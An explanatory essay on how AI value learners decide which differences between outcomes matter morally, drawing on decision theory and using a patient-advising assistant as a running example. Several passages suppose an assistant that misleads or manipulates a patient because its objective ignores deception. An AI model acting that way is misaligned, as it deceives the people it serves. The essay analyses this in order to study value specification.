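# How a value learner decides which differences between outcomes matter morally

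## What counts as the same outcome, and why a value learner has to decide

A value learner is an AI system that infers how to evaluate outcomes from human behaviour, judgements or instructions, and then acts on that evaluation. Researchers turned to the idea because it seems nearly impossible to write out human values completely enough for a machine to pursue them literally. Much of the work concerns which outcomes people prefer and how strongly. But before outcomes can be ranked, there must be a rule for when two courses of events count as the same outcome. This rule is called the individuation of outcomes. It matters morally because a difference that the rule leaves out can never make one option better than another.

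Soares (2015) was early to notice this gap, in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A program that recognises cats sorts images, and we know how to represent images as data. A value learner has to sort outcomes, which are harder to specify. Soares asked, "What are outcomes?" and then proceeded with an admittedly simplified picture.

### Sixteen histories

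Suppose an AI assistant advises a patient about an operation. Four yes/no features describe everything that can happen: whether she has surgery, whether she recovers, whether the assistant misleads her, and whether the appointment falls on a Tuesday. Each full set of answers is a world-history, a complete course of events that includes the agent's own acts and how each result came about. There are sixteen possible histories in this example. Real histories have endless features, but four are enough to show the problem.

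Suppose that only recovery and misleading matter. Surgery then matters only as a means to recovery, and the weekday does not matter. The learner can group histories that match on both recovery and misleading, and treat the histories in each group as interchangeable. Each group is an outcome, and there are four outcomes with four histories in each.

Together the four groups form a partition. LibreTexts' *Bell Numbers* defines a partition of a set as a collection of non-empty, non-overlapping subsets that together contain every member. One partition is finer than another, and the other coarser, if it keeps all the other's distinctions and adds some. If the learner also keeps track of the weekday, it has eight outcomes and a finer partition; if it stops tracking whether the assistant misled the patient, it has two outcomes and a coarser one. Many pairs of partitions can't be ranked this way.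 Sorting by recovery and weekday also gives four groups, but it is neither finer nor coarser than sorting by recovery and misleading, because it replaces a distinction that matters morally with one that doesn't.

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, provides the vocabulary for ranking outcomes. The basic relation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) is weak preference: the patient finds B at least as good as A. She strictly prefers B if she finds B at least as good as A but does not find A at least as good as B. If she finds each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. Two outcomes can differ even if she is indifferent between them. For example, if she cared about honesty exactly as much as about her health, she would be indifferent between recovering after a deception and staying ill after frank advice. If she came to care slightly more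 about honesty, she would prefer the second outcome, but a learner that had treated the two as the same outcome could not represent that preference.

Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, suggested measuring how much a person prefers one outcome to another by using lotteries, which yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. We assign a utility of 1 to the patient's best outcome, recovering after honest advice, and 0 to her worst, staying ill after the assistant misled her. We then ask her which lottery between those two she finds exactly as good as recovering after the assistant misled her. If she names the lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome, recovering after being misled has a utility of 0.8. We'll suppose that the same procedure gives staying ill after honest advice a utility of 0.2.

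| | Honest assistant | Misleading assistant |
|---|---|---|
| She recovers | 1 | 0.8 |
| She stays ill | 0.2 | 0 |

The zero and unit of a utility scale are conventions, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are not. The value of any lottery is its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

Machine-learning researchers also choose a partition when they decide whether a reward function, a rule that assigns the numbers an agent tries to maximise, should apply to states or to histories. Rohin Shah points out in *What is ambitious value learning?* that rewards in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and reward, typically depend only on states. The project he describes tries to learn from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what people care about, and this function can depend on the whole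 history. If the final state records the patient's health but not what the assistant told her, a reward based on that state will be the same whether the assistant was honest or dishonest with her. People often care about that difference. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who makes the choice.

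Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) gave an early formal statement of value learning. In the passage quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry *Value learning*, the designer gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one, and the agent assigns each a probability based on its interactions so far. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the aim as optimising the environment for an unknown, true utility function. On either description, whoever chooses the functions in the pool decides which outcomes can count as different. If every function gives honest and dishonest recoveries the same utility, no evidence can lead the agent to value them differently, because learning only shifts probability among the functions in the pool. The same limit applies to chatbots that developers train with a reward model, which is a reward function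 learned from human judgements. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the optimisation relies only on that model, so training can't take account of a distinction the model doesn't make.

### Choosing among ten billion partitions

Nobody tells the learner at the outset that only recovery and misleading matter. If it may assume that some subset of the four features is all that matters, it has 2⁴ = 16 candidate partitions, and four yes/no answers are enough to identify the right one. The candidates range from the partition that keeps every feature and has sixteen outcomes to the one that drops every feature and has a single outcome, which leaves nothing to choose between.

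Moral views need not take that form. Someone might hold that misleading the patient matters only if she stays ill. This view has three outcomes: the eight histories in which she recovers, the four in which she stays ill after honest advice, and the four in which she stays ill after the assistant misled her. No subset of the features produces that partition. A learner that has to allow for every such view must consider every possible way of sorting sixteen histories into groups. Three histories can be grouped in five ways, but for sixteen, OEIS's *Bell or exponential numbers*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives 10,480,142,147. A fifth yes/no feature would make 32 histories, and even 26 can be grouped in more than 49 quintillion ways.

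The number of partitions is the smaller problem, since in principle 34 yes/no questions, each ruling out roughly half of them, would single out one in ten billion. The larger problem is that without the feature rule, a verdict about one pair of histories no longer applies to similar pairs. Suppose the learner is told that an honest recovery on a Tuesday is the same outcome as an otherwise identical recovery on a Wednesday. Under the feature rule, that verdict settles all eight pairs of histories that differ only in the weekday. Without the rule, it settles one pair and leaves the other seven open, so the weekday might still matter when the operation fails. That possibility sounds silly only because people already assume the rule.

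So the learner needs a restriction from somewhere. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that gets it from its designers, who fix the list of values in advance. For the patient, the list might be health and honesty. Experts compare options with respect to each value separately, and the system infers a scoring function for each value from those comparisons. This makes the problem smaller, but the system still has to learn from examples which features of a history bear on health. If most of the good examples happened on Tuesdays, it can still count the weekday as one of those features.

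### Merging too much and separating too much

A learner can go wrong by merging histories that differ morally. For example, honest advice might give a patient a 70 per cent chance of recovery, and misleading advice 80 per cent, because frightened patients agree to surgery more readily. With the utilities in the table, honest advice has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and misleading advice has 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.64. Misleading her would be better only if it raised her chance of recovery above 95 per cent. A learner that tracks only recovery would compare 0.7 with 0.8 and choose the misleading advice.

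It will also do so systematically. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In one of Soares's examples, the goal is to produce as many signs of positive human emotion as possible. The goal contains nothing about the size or moral worth of whatever gives those signs, so the best solution is a vast number of cheap animatronic figures. Similarly, the assistant that tracks only recovery will mislead whenever doing so improves recovery, even slightly, because its objective doesn't count misleading as a loss.

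Even the number that a learner attaches to a merged outcome is unreliable. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the value of a coarse description is the average value of the finer ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities given that description. "She recovers" is worth 0.8 if the assistant misled the patient and 1 if it did not. If assistants misled one in ten of the recovering patients in the training data, the average is 0.98. An assistant that learns 0.98 and then misleads every patient gets recoveries worth only 0.8, because its own conduct has changed the mix of histories behind the average.

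Leonard Savage's rival theory requires outcomes to be specific in every way that matters for their evaluation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, lemonade is better on hot days, so "I drink lemonade this weekend" is not specific enough, and the outcome must also include the weather. The requirement is sensible, but only someone who already knows what matters can apply it, and a value learner is still trying to find that out.

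Merging outcomes can also hide good options. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and see two possibilities, dividing it or fighting over it. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Once they notice that "divide the orange" covers several different divisions, they can choose one that suits both better than the deal they first had in mind. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, refining one's options has strictly positive expected value. They assume that an agent's present value for a coarse option equals the value she expects to give it after refining, and that the finer options may turn out to differ in value. Refining therefore leaves the expected average unchanged but lets her choose the better of the finer options. If an option worth 5 turns out to be an even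 mixture of a 7 and a 3, she can choose the 7. Their formula for the gain does not subtract the effort of refining, which for a value learner takes up human attention.

The opposite error, separating histories that do not differ morally, becomes a problem here because it adds comparisons. Four outcomes make six pairs to compare. Distinguishing them by weekday as well makes eight outcomes and 28 pairs, and separating all sixteen histories makes 120 pairs. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking its operators about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the operators have lost interest.

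A learner can also come to value a distinction that doesn't matter morally. Soares retells a parable about a classifier meant to find tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one, so the classifier learned to detect brightness instead. Similarly, a learner whose records of contented patients come mostly from a clinic that operates on Tuesdays might delay an urgent operation until a Tuesday. It is more likely to make this mistake about surgery itself, because patients who choose surgery in order to recover can look as if they value surgery for its own sake. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticises the usual method of inferring a single utility function from behaviour on these grounds, because the function cannot represent whether a person values one thing for its expected contribution to another.

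Merging too much is harder to repair than separating too much. A learner that separates too much can still get the evaluation right by giving both outcomes the same utility, but one that merges too much can't, because no single number for "she recovers" is both 1 and 0.8. This is a reason to prefer finer partitions, but a poor reason to go as far as sixteen outcomes. With that many, the learner can apply what it finds out about one history to another only if some further rule connects them. An agent that may draw any distinction it likes can also make almost any pattern of choice look consistent, a danger that Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, credits John Broome with pointing out.

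### The same history without the misleading

The four features are not independent, although so far we have treated them as if each could be changed on its own. The patient agreed to the operation because of the misleading advice. Suppose the assistant misled her, she had surgery and she recovered, all after an appointment on a Tuesday. If we remove the misleading advice from this history, it is unclear whether the surgery and recovery should stay in it.

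One answer changes only that feature, so the assistant is honest and the patient still has surgery and recovers. The other answer removes the misleading advice and lets events follow from there. After honest advice she would have declined the operation and, we can suppose, stayed ill. This second counterpart differs from the original in three features: the assistant's honesty, the surgery and the recovery.

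The table gives the original history a utility of 0.8. The counterpart that holds surgery fixed gets 1, so by that comparison the misleading made things worse by 0.2. The counterpart that lets surgery change gets 0.2, so by that comparison the misleading appears to have made things better by 0.6. The two verdicts are opposite even though the partition and the utilities are the same.

Both readings are defensible. Holding surgery fixed isolates the misleading, but it describes a patient who agreed to the operation for some other reason, and the four features don't include that reason. Letting surgery change describes what honesty would have led to, but it mixes a loss of health with a gain in honesty, so the comparison alone can't show whether the misleading matters morally. It also requires knowing which features cause which, and a list of the sixteen histories doesn't contain that information.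 Manipulation, roughly influence on a person's choices or values by illegitimate means, tends to cause other differences in this way, since its purpose is usually to change what the person does. A learner instructed to treat two histories as "the same outcome apart from manipulation" could therefore choose either counterpart and still be following its instructions.

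## When decision theory treats two outcomes as different

Decision theorists had to ask what counts as part of an outcome long before anyone tried to build a value learner. Some sensible people make choices that seem inconsistent until the circumstances of each choice are counted as part of its outcome. But counting circumstances this way can make foolish choices consistent too.

### Maurice's holidays

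The philosopher John Broome gave the standard example in *Weighing Goods* (1991). As Filipović retells it, a man named Maurice chooses between two holiday options at a time. He picks home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he picks mountaineering over home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home instead of going to the mountains. He considers choosing Rome over the mountains cultured rather than cowardly.

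Maurice's preferences violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. No utility function with only three outcomes can fit his preferences, because home would need a higher utility than Rome, Rome a higher utility than mountaineering, and mountaineering a higher utility than home. A value learner that recognised only those three outcomes would have to treat at least one of his choices as a mistake.

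His reasons make sense, though, and they suggest a fourth outcome. Staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down mountaineering, but merely restful if he has turned down Rome. If we treat these as separate outcomes, his ranking from best to worst is home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice. This ranking is transitive, and utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit all three of his choices. Philosophers call this reindividuation, and it works just as well for Sen's polite guest, who always takes the second-largest slice of cake.

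### A repair that fits any choices

Filipović's character Herb shows the problem with splitting outcomes freely. Herb wants only a high return on his investments, yet he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb becomes as consistent as Maurice.

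The trick also works for choices that don't involve shares. For any cycle in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can replace A with "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The person then ranks "A when the alternative is B" first, followed by B, C and "A when the alternative is C". To cover every possible set of choices, we attach to each option the full list of options available with it, so that each outcome appears in only one choice situation. We can then give the chosen outcome a utility of 1 and the rejected ones 0 without any choice conflicting with another.

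Five options, for example, make ten pairs, and so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of strict choice. Only 120 of these are transitive, one for each way of ranking the five options. Transitivity therefore normally rules out 904 patterns, but after the relabelling it rules out none.

Broome used this result against a view descended from David Hume. As Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) uses the term, a Humean believes that no preference is irrational on its own. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as intransitive ones. If people may redescribe outcomes without limit, this addition rules nothing out, and the moderate view is no different from the extreme one. Decision theorists had seen the danger earlier. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint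 that "no longer is zero the same as zero" once regret is put into the description of a prize.

A value learner infers a person's values from their choices, a use of decision theory that Lara Buchak, in her handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, calls interpretive. She points out that if the agent may draw maximally fine distinctions, many incompatible readings of the agent's beliefs and desires fit the same choices. Suppose a patient has picked an honest adviser over a misleading one nine times. Her choices fit a utility function on which she values honesty, but also one on which she values honesty on those nine dates and prefers deception on every other date. A learner that allows unlimited distinctions has no evidence against the second function, so it has no basis for predicting her tenth choice. It also can't recognise a mistake, because if she selects the misleading adviser by pressing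 the wrong button, it can always find some feature of that day that makes the choice look deliberate.

### Broome's justifiers

Broome's remedy is a principle of individuation under which two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a justifier. A justifier is a difference that makes it rational to prefer one outcome to the other. If cowardice makes staying at home worse, Maurice may count staying at home as two different outcomes. If the presence of Volkswagen shares makes no difference to how good it is to own Fiat, Herb may not do the same with owning Fiat, and his preferences are irrational.

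Broome also states the rule as a rational requirement of indifference. People may describe outcomes as finely as they like, but they must be indifferent between any two that do not differ in a justifier. Buchak notes that the two forms permit the same choices. But merged outcomes are harder to correct than separate ones with equal utilities, so designers who aren't sure their list of justifiers is complete should prefer the requirement of indifference.

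Either way, somebody has to say which differences are justifiers, and Filipović doubts that anyone can do this without arguing in a circle. He imagines that Maurice, if he stayed at home, would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to visit any. The silliness justifies splitting "home" if it changes the value of the evening. But to decide whether it does, we need to know whether Maurice can rationally distinguish a silly evening from an ordinary one. If silliness counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred does not, since each is an unpleasant feeling that a particular alternative causes. Filipović concludes that Broome would need a list of permitted feelings.

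The circularity is a bigger problem for a value learner, because the list of justifiers is a large part of what it is supposed to learn. Designers can avoid the circularity by supplying a list, but they then decide for themselves, before the learner has any input from patients, whether being misled makes a recovery worse.

Using justifiers can also misdescribe the person. A second Maurice might make the same choices without ever having thought about cowardice or noticed that his preferences run in a circle. Cowardice would still justify the distinction, so Broome's principle would let us split "home" for him too, and we would attribute to him consistent preferences that he does not hold. James Dreier made this objection in 1996, and Baccelli and Mongin endorse it. They would keep Broome's principle as a fallback, a charitable guess for cases where nobody can find out what the agent's reasons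 were. That seems a sensible role for it in a learner too, provided the learner drops the guess when evidence contradicts it.

### Asking the agent instead

Dreier's alternative relies on preferences that no choice could reveal. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and "home, having turned down Rome", because if mountaineering is available, he turns it down by staying home. He can still imagine the comparison. On the finer description, he prefers home without cowardice to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity commits him to preferring home without cowardice to mountaineering. If he says he would still rather climb, even if staying home weren't cowardly, his preferences are intransitive even on the finer description.

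This lets transitivity rule out some preferences, but perhaps not enough of them. Filipović observes that Herb can pass the test. Herb likes Fiat shares when Renault is the alternative, so he may well say that he prefers them to Volkswagen shares, and he can supply any other imagined preferences the test requires while his actual choices remain circular.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that the test also rejects people it should pass. His Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because Italy makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. She has no reason to prefer home to mountaineering under any description, so she fails the question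 that Maurice passes. The counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the outcome she needs to split is Rome, and she would pass if the question were about Rome without homesickness. But somebody would have to know to ask that question, and Mamou objects that a person might have to check every such comparison before claiming to be rational.

If ten options are offered two at a time, and each option counts as a different outcome for each of its nine alternatives, there are 90 outcomes. A learner could then have 4,005 pairs of outcomes to check, only 45 of which are choices that anyone could face. A learner that only watches behaviour gets no direct evidence about the other 3,960. One that can ask questions may get answers, though Baccelli and Mongin doubt that people always understand a theorist's distinctions well enough to say whether they share them.

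Buchak takes Dreier's position to imply that two outcomes are different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. Read literally, this rule would treat the patient's recovery after a deception and her illness after frank advice as the same outcome if she valued them equally, so a learner using it could not record a later change in her priorities.

Philip Pettit's proposal avoids this. He holds that people are moved by the properties an option has, and that two outcomes differ if and only if they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid. In Mamou's example, John wants to go to the cinema but doesn't want to disappoint his mother, who hopes to spend the evening with him. Going to the cinema therefore has one property he desires and one he wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that the proposal is independent of Dreier's, because the properties someone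 desires are the reasons for her preferences, and a theorist who looked for either would end up with the same description. But properties are more useful to a learner than a list of preferred pairs. Once it has learned that Maurice hates being a coward, it can apply this to a swimming trip it has never seen him consider. Herb's case remains a problem, because "available alongside Volkswagen" is a property he wants to avoid in Fiat shares.

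Mamou thinks decision theorists can leave the choice of description to a separate theory of representation, which nobody has yet written. To apply decision theory, he argues, we must assume that the description of the problem contains everything the agent cares about. Maurice can offer the description with three outcomes or the one with four, but he can't claim that both are complete. He is irrational if the first is complete, but not if the second is.

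Mamou's best evidence is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most subjects prefer a programme that will save 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, most prefer a one-third chance that nobody will die to the certainty that 400 will. Psychologists usually call these answers inconsistent. Mamou replies that they are inconsistent only if "saved" and "not dead" describe the same outcome for the subjects. A value learner trained on answers like these has to decide whether wording is part of the outcome, and if it decides that it is, it will treat a framing effect as a moral conviction.

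Mamou's division of labour protects decision theory from Broome's argument, but it doesn't help anyone who has to describe the outcomes, as a value learner does. Herb would sincerely include the alternatives in his description because they matter to him.

### Filipović's dilemma

Filipović argues that the limits on splitting outcomes depend either on the agent's own interests or on something outside them. If they depend on her interests, the agent uses the same interests to decide what counts as an outcome and then to rank the outcomes. Whenever she places A both above and below B, she has some reason for it, and that reason is enough to split A into different outcomes. Banning distinctions based only on which alternatives are available would not help. Herb could say that Italian shares do badly against German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. That reason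 is silly, but it concerns the companies' countries and not just the other options.

If the limits come from outside, the agent must sometimes treat two things as equal even though she regards them as different. The rules of consistency can't explain why she should, so a further normative theory has to. Filipović thinks such a theory is possible but expects it to vary with context, because what counts as cowardly, for example, depends on the culture and the occasion.

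Another common defence of transitivity appeals to money. With the finer preferences above, suppose Maurice holds a mountaineering ticket. He pays a trader a small fee to exchange it for a trip to Rome, then a second fee to exchange Rome for staying at home. The trader then offers mountaineering again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third fee and is back where he started. On the earlier utilities, his holiday went from 1 to 2 to 3, fell to 0 when the trader made the last offer, and rose to 1 when he accepted it. Broome considers the trick unfair and compares it to stealing someone's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader knew nothing that Maurice didn't know. A value learner that counted every accepted trade as an improvement would record three improvements. To detect the loss, it would have to recognise that its own offers can change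 the value of what a person already has.

Filipović proposes that we stop splitting outcomes by their alternatives. Staying at home is then one outcome, whatever Maurice turned down, and cowardice is one of his reasons for ranking it low in one comparison but not in another. On this view his preferences are intransitive but rational, and transitivity is required only in some domains. In others a person might do better to take the first acceptable option, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he takes the first one he can get and never starts the trader's circle of trades. Filipović calls the proposal a brief draft and leaves open which domains call for which method. The proposal makes a learner's task harder, because no single utility function over the coarse outcomes can represent intransitive preferences, and the learner would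 first have to work out which method a person was using.

The proposal can still count manipulation as a difference between outcomes. Filipović allows outcomes to differ in their history and borrows an example from Dreier, in which 100 dollars that someone stole are not the same as 100 dollars that someone received as a gift. This difference doesn't depend on what else the person could have had. Whether an assistant misled a patient is usually a historical difference too, so even someone who refuses to split Maurice's "home" into separate outcomes can distinguish a recovery in which the assistant was honest from one in which it misled the patient. The difference is less clearly historical if the assistant misled her by hiding another treatment, because the wrong then depends partly on the alternatives.

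### Adding a feature everywhere or nowhere

None of these rules prevents someone from adding a feature only where it helps. Baccelli and Mongin show this with a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In the puzzle, someone draws one of 100 numbered balls, and the prizes are in millions of francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
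| First choice: risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice: safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice: riskier | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this combination, because within each choice the options differ only on balls 1 to 11, and on those balls the two choices are identical. The usual repair is to describe the outcome of drawing ball 11 differently in each choice. Someone who gambles in the first choice and draws that ball has given up a certain 100 million, so her outcome is "nothing, with regret". In the second choice she would probably have won nothing anyway, so her outcome is just "nothing". Once these count as different outcomes, the combination no longer conflicts with the theory.

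Baccelli and Mongin object that the repair adds regret to too few outcomes. Someone who plays safe and draws ball 5 has missed out on 500 million, and she might regret that too. Once every outcome in the table includes any regret it would cause, whether the repair works depends on how the regrets compare. Designers could make the same mistake with manipulation. If they record it only in the histories where it explains a puzzling choice, they can make the data look consistent without learning how much anyone minds it. They have to record it wherever it occurs, even where it makes the choices harder to explain.

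### How a good was allocated

Fairness is the closest precedent for counting manipulation as part of an outcome. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) describe a doctor who has one donated kidney and two patients with equal need, equal prospects and equal time on the waiting list. Many people think she should toss a coin. Yet it is equally good whichever patient gets the kidney, and one of them gets it however the coin lands. By the principle of State Dominance, two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state of the world. Tossing the coin would then be no better than giving the kidney to one of the patients without a toss.

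A mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose between them. This example comes from Machina (1989), *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. The economist Peter Diamond (1967) used a similar case in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* to argue against John Harsanyi's derivation of utilitarianism from the theory of rational choice.

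Broome replies to Diamond by counting the procedure as part of the outcome. Suppose a child's getting the treat is worth 1 if the mother picked that child and 1.1 if the child won a fair toss. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.1, which is more than 1, so preferring the toss no longer violates State Dominance. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues more generally that all the apparent violations of expected utility theory disappear if outcomes are described in enough detail.

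Describing the outcomes more finely also explains why the mother should stop after one toss. Suppose her daughter wins. If the outcome is only "my daughter gets the treat", the mother is back where she started, preferring a toss to giving her daughter the treat outright, so she has the same reason to toss again. If the outcome is "my daughter gets the treat after winning a fair toss", the earlier toss has already given it the value that made tossing worthwhile, and a second toss would add nothing.

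Bradley and Stefánsson compare the redescription to distinguishing between getting something honestly and getting it dishonestly. This is very nearly the patient's case, where the gap of 0.2 between her honest and dishonest recoveries has the same role as the mother's 0.1. Philosophers who recast whole moral theories as consequentialist make the same move.

The precedent shows that a consistent agent may count manipulation as a difference between outcomes, but not that she must. For that we need one of the rules above, and manipulation poses a problem for the rules that depend on the agent's own attitudes. An assistant might persuade a patient that she doesn't mind being misled. If outcomes differ only when she cares about the difference, persuading her would remove the distinction that counted against manipulating her. Broome's justifiers avoid this problem because, on his view, the deception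 may be just as bad after she changes her mind. But they require a theory of what makes deception bad, which is the burden Filipović identified.

The coin toss can also be defended without redescribing the outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest that chances are valuable in themselves, and that a half-chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. If each patient's half-chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 of a kidney, the toss provides the value of 1.2 kidneys, while giving the kidney to one patient without a toss provides the value of 1. They leave open whether to express this by refining the outcomes to include chances or by giving up State Dominance. So a learner can't infer just from people's preference for a coin toss that they treat outcomes as different when the procedures behind them differ.

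### A conflict with Savage's framework

Finely distinguished outcomes also create a technical problem for Savage's decision theory. Savage defined an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes. In Buchak's example, breaking a sixth egg into an omelette yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. Savage derived an agent's probabilities and utilities from her preferences over acts, and he assumed that she has preferences over every such function, whatever outcomes it assigns to states. These include constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. Filipović notes that constant acts are rarely real options.

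With coarse-grained outcomes, the assumption is only far-fetched, since we can imagine some device that produces a six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. With fine-grained outcomes, it can be contradictory. A constant act would have to yield "the son gets the treat by winning a fair toss" whether the coin lands heads or tails, but if he gets the treat either way, the toss wasn't fair. Similarly, no act could yield "she recovers after the assistant misled her" in a state where the assistant was switched off all day.

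Impossible acts matter because Savage's method uses constant acts to separate how much the agent values an outcome from how likely she thinks each state is. Without constant acts, a learner loses the comparisons it needs to do this, and if it invents those comparisons, it is guessing about choices nobody could make. Coarse outcomes don't help because, as Mamou explains, Savage's theory also requires an outcome to be equally desirable in every state, which is why the outcome in the lemonade example had to include the weather. But "lemonade on a hot day" can't occur on a cold day, so no possible act gives that outcome in every state.

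Jeffrey's theory avoids the conflict by treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, so it doesn't need impossible combinations. The value of Maurice's "home" is then the weighted average of its two versions. If he turns down mountaineering one in four of the times he stays at home, "home" is worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 0 = 2.25, which is better than Rome. If he does so three in four times, it is worth 0.75, which is worse than mountaineering. Jeffrey's theory still has no rule for whether cowardice belongs in the description, so in Mamou's view it needs a theory of representation as much as Savage's does. It is also less informative for a learner because, as Buchak notes, preferences fix probabilities and utilities less tightly than in Savage's theory. Even someone's complete preferences can fit more than one account of what she believes and values.

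## Describing a moral theory by the properties it counts as relevant

Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart needs a list of justifiers, the differences that make a preference rational. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, include such a list in their description of a moral theory, which consists of the properties of the options that matter in each situation and how those properties weigh against one another. Almost any moral view can be described this way, so a value learner can't use the format to work out which view is correct. But the format does show that the learner has to find out both the relevant properties and their weights, and that verdicts and behaviour can settle little of this.

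### From properties to verdicts

A context K is a situation in which someone has to choose, and [K] is the set of options available in it. A theory's rightness function R gives the set of permissible options, R(K). If R(K) is empty, the person faces a moral dilemma. The rightness function contains all of the theory's practical advice but not the reasons for it.

Dietrich and List add the reasons by attaching properties to pairs of an option and a context. An option property depends only on the option, so a vegetarian meal is vegetarian on every menu. A context property depends only on the context, such as whether the menu offers more than one dish. A relational property depends on both, since the same meal can have the most calories on one menu but not on another.

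A function N assigns to each context the set N(K) of properties that matter there, and N(x, K) is the set of those that option x has. A weighing relation then compares sets of properties. S ⊵ T means that S outweighs T or ties with it, and S ▷ T means that S strictly outweighs T. An option is permissible if its relevant properties outweigh or tie with those of every available option:

R(K) = {x in [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y in [K]}

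It follows that two options with the same relevant properties in a context must receive the same verdict. If N(x, K) and N(y, K) are the same set, they outweigh the same things, so x and y either both pass the test or both fail it. N therefore sorts the options in a context into groups that the theory treats as interchangeable, which is what a rule of individuation does. Verdicts can still differ across contexts, because an option can become impermissible when a better one is added, even if its own relevant properties stay the same.

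Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, had already used this framework to explain people's actual choices. They turn the guarantee into a test that a person's choices fail if they distinguish between options that share every candidate property. If a patient reliably accepts one adviser and rejects another who has all the same properties on the learner's list, the list is missing something she cares about.

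### The polite guest's cake

In Sen's example, a dinner guest can choose a big slice of cake (x), a medium one (y) or a small one (z). The only impolite choice is the biggest slice on offer, so the set of permissible choices is R(K) = {y, z}. Once somebody else has taken x, the medium slice is the biggest, so R(K′) = {z}. No single ranking of the slices gives both results, because if y is permissible in K, it must rank at least as high as z, and then it would be permissible in K′ too.

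One relational property solves the problem. Let a slice be polite if it is not the biggest on offer, let N(K) = {polite} in every context, and let {polite} ▷ ∅, where ∅ is the empty set.

| | Relevant properties in K | Relevant properties in K′ |
|---|---|---|
| Big slice x | none | not available |
| Medium slice y | polite | none |
| Small slice z | polite | polite |

The formula now permits y and z in K but only z in K′. The medium slice, y, is the same option in both, but it loses a property when the big slice is removed. If z is the only slice left, it is the biggest on offer and has no relevant properties. The guest may then eat it only if the empty set ties with itself. Otherwise, she faces a moral dilemma.

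### Two views of the patient

Suppose the assistant knows what will follow from anything it might tell the patient, so that each of its options is a complete history. On the view that only recovery counts, N(K) = {recovery} and {recovery} ▷ ∅. On the view that being misled counts as well, N(K) = {recovery, misled}, and the weighing relation is

{recovery} ▷ {recovery, misled} ▷ ∅ ▷ {misled},

which is the order of the utilities 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 used earlier.

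Now suppose the patient would decline the operation and stay ill after honest advice, but would recover after misleading advice. Both views permit only the misleading advice. They differ when she would recover either way, because the recovery view then permits both kinds of advice, while the other view permits only honest advice. A learner that had seen only hard cases, in which honest advice leaves the patient ill, could not distinguish the two views.

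Moral views can also have the same N but different weighing relations. Someone who thinks no benefit justifies misleading a patient would rank ∅ above {recovery, misled} and require honesty even in the hard case. On the view that misleading the patient matters only if she stays ill, {recovery} ties with {recovery, misled}. No subset of the four features could produce that view's three outcomes, but N and the weighing relation together can. How much being misled matters then depends on what else is true, a possibility the philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls the holism of reasons.

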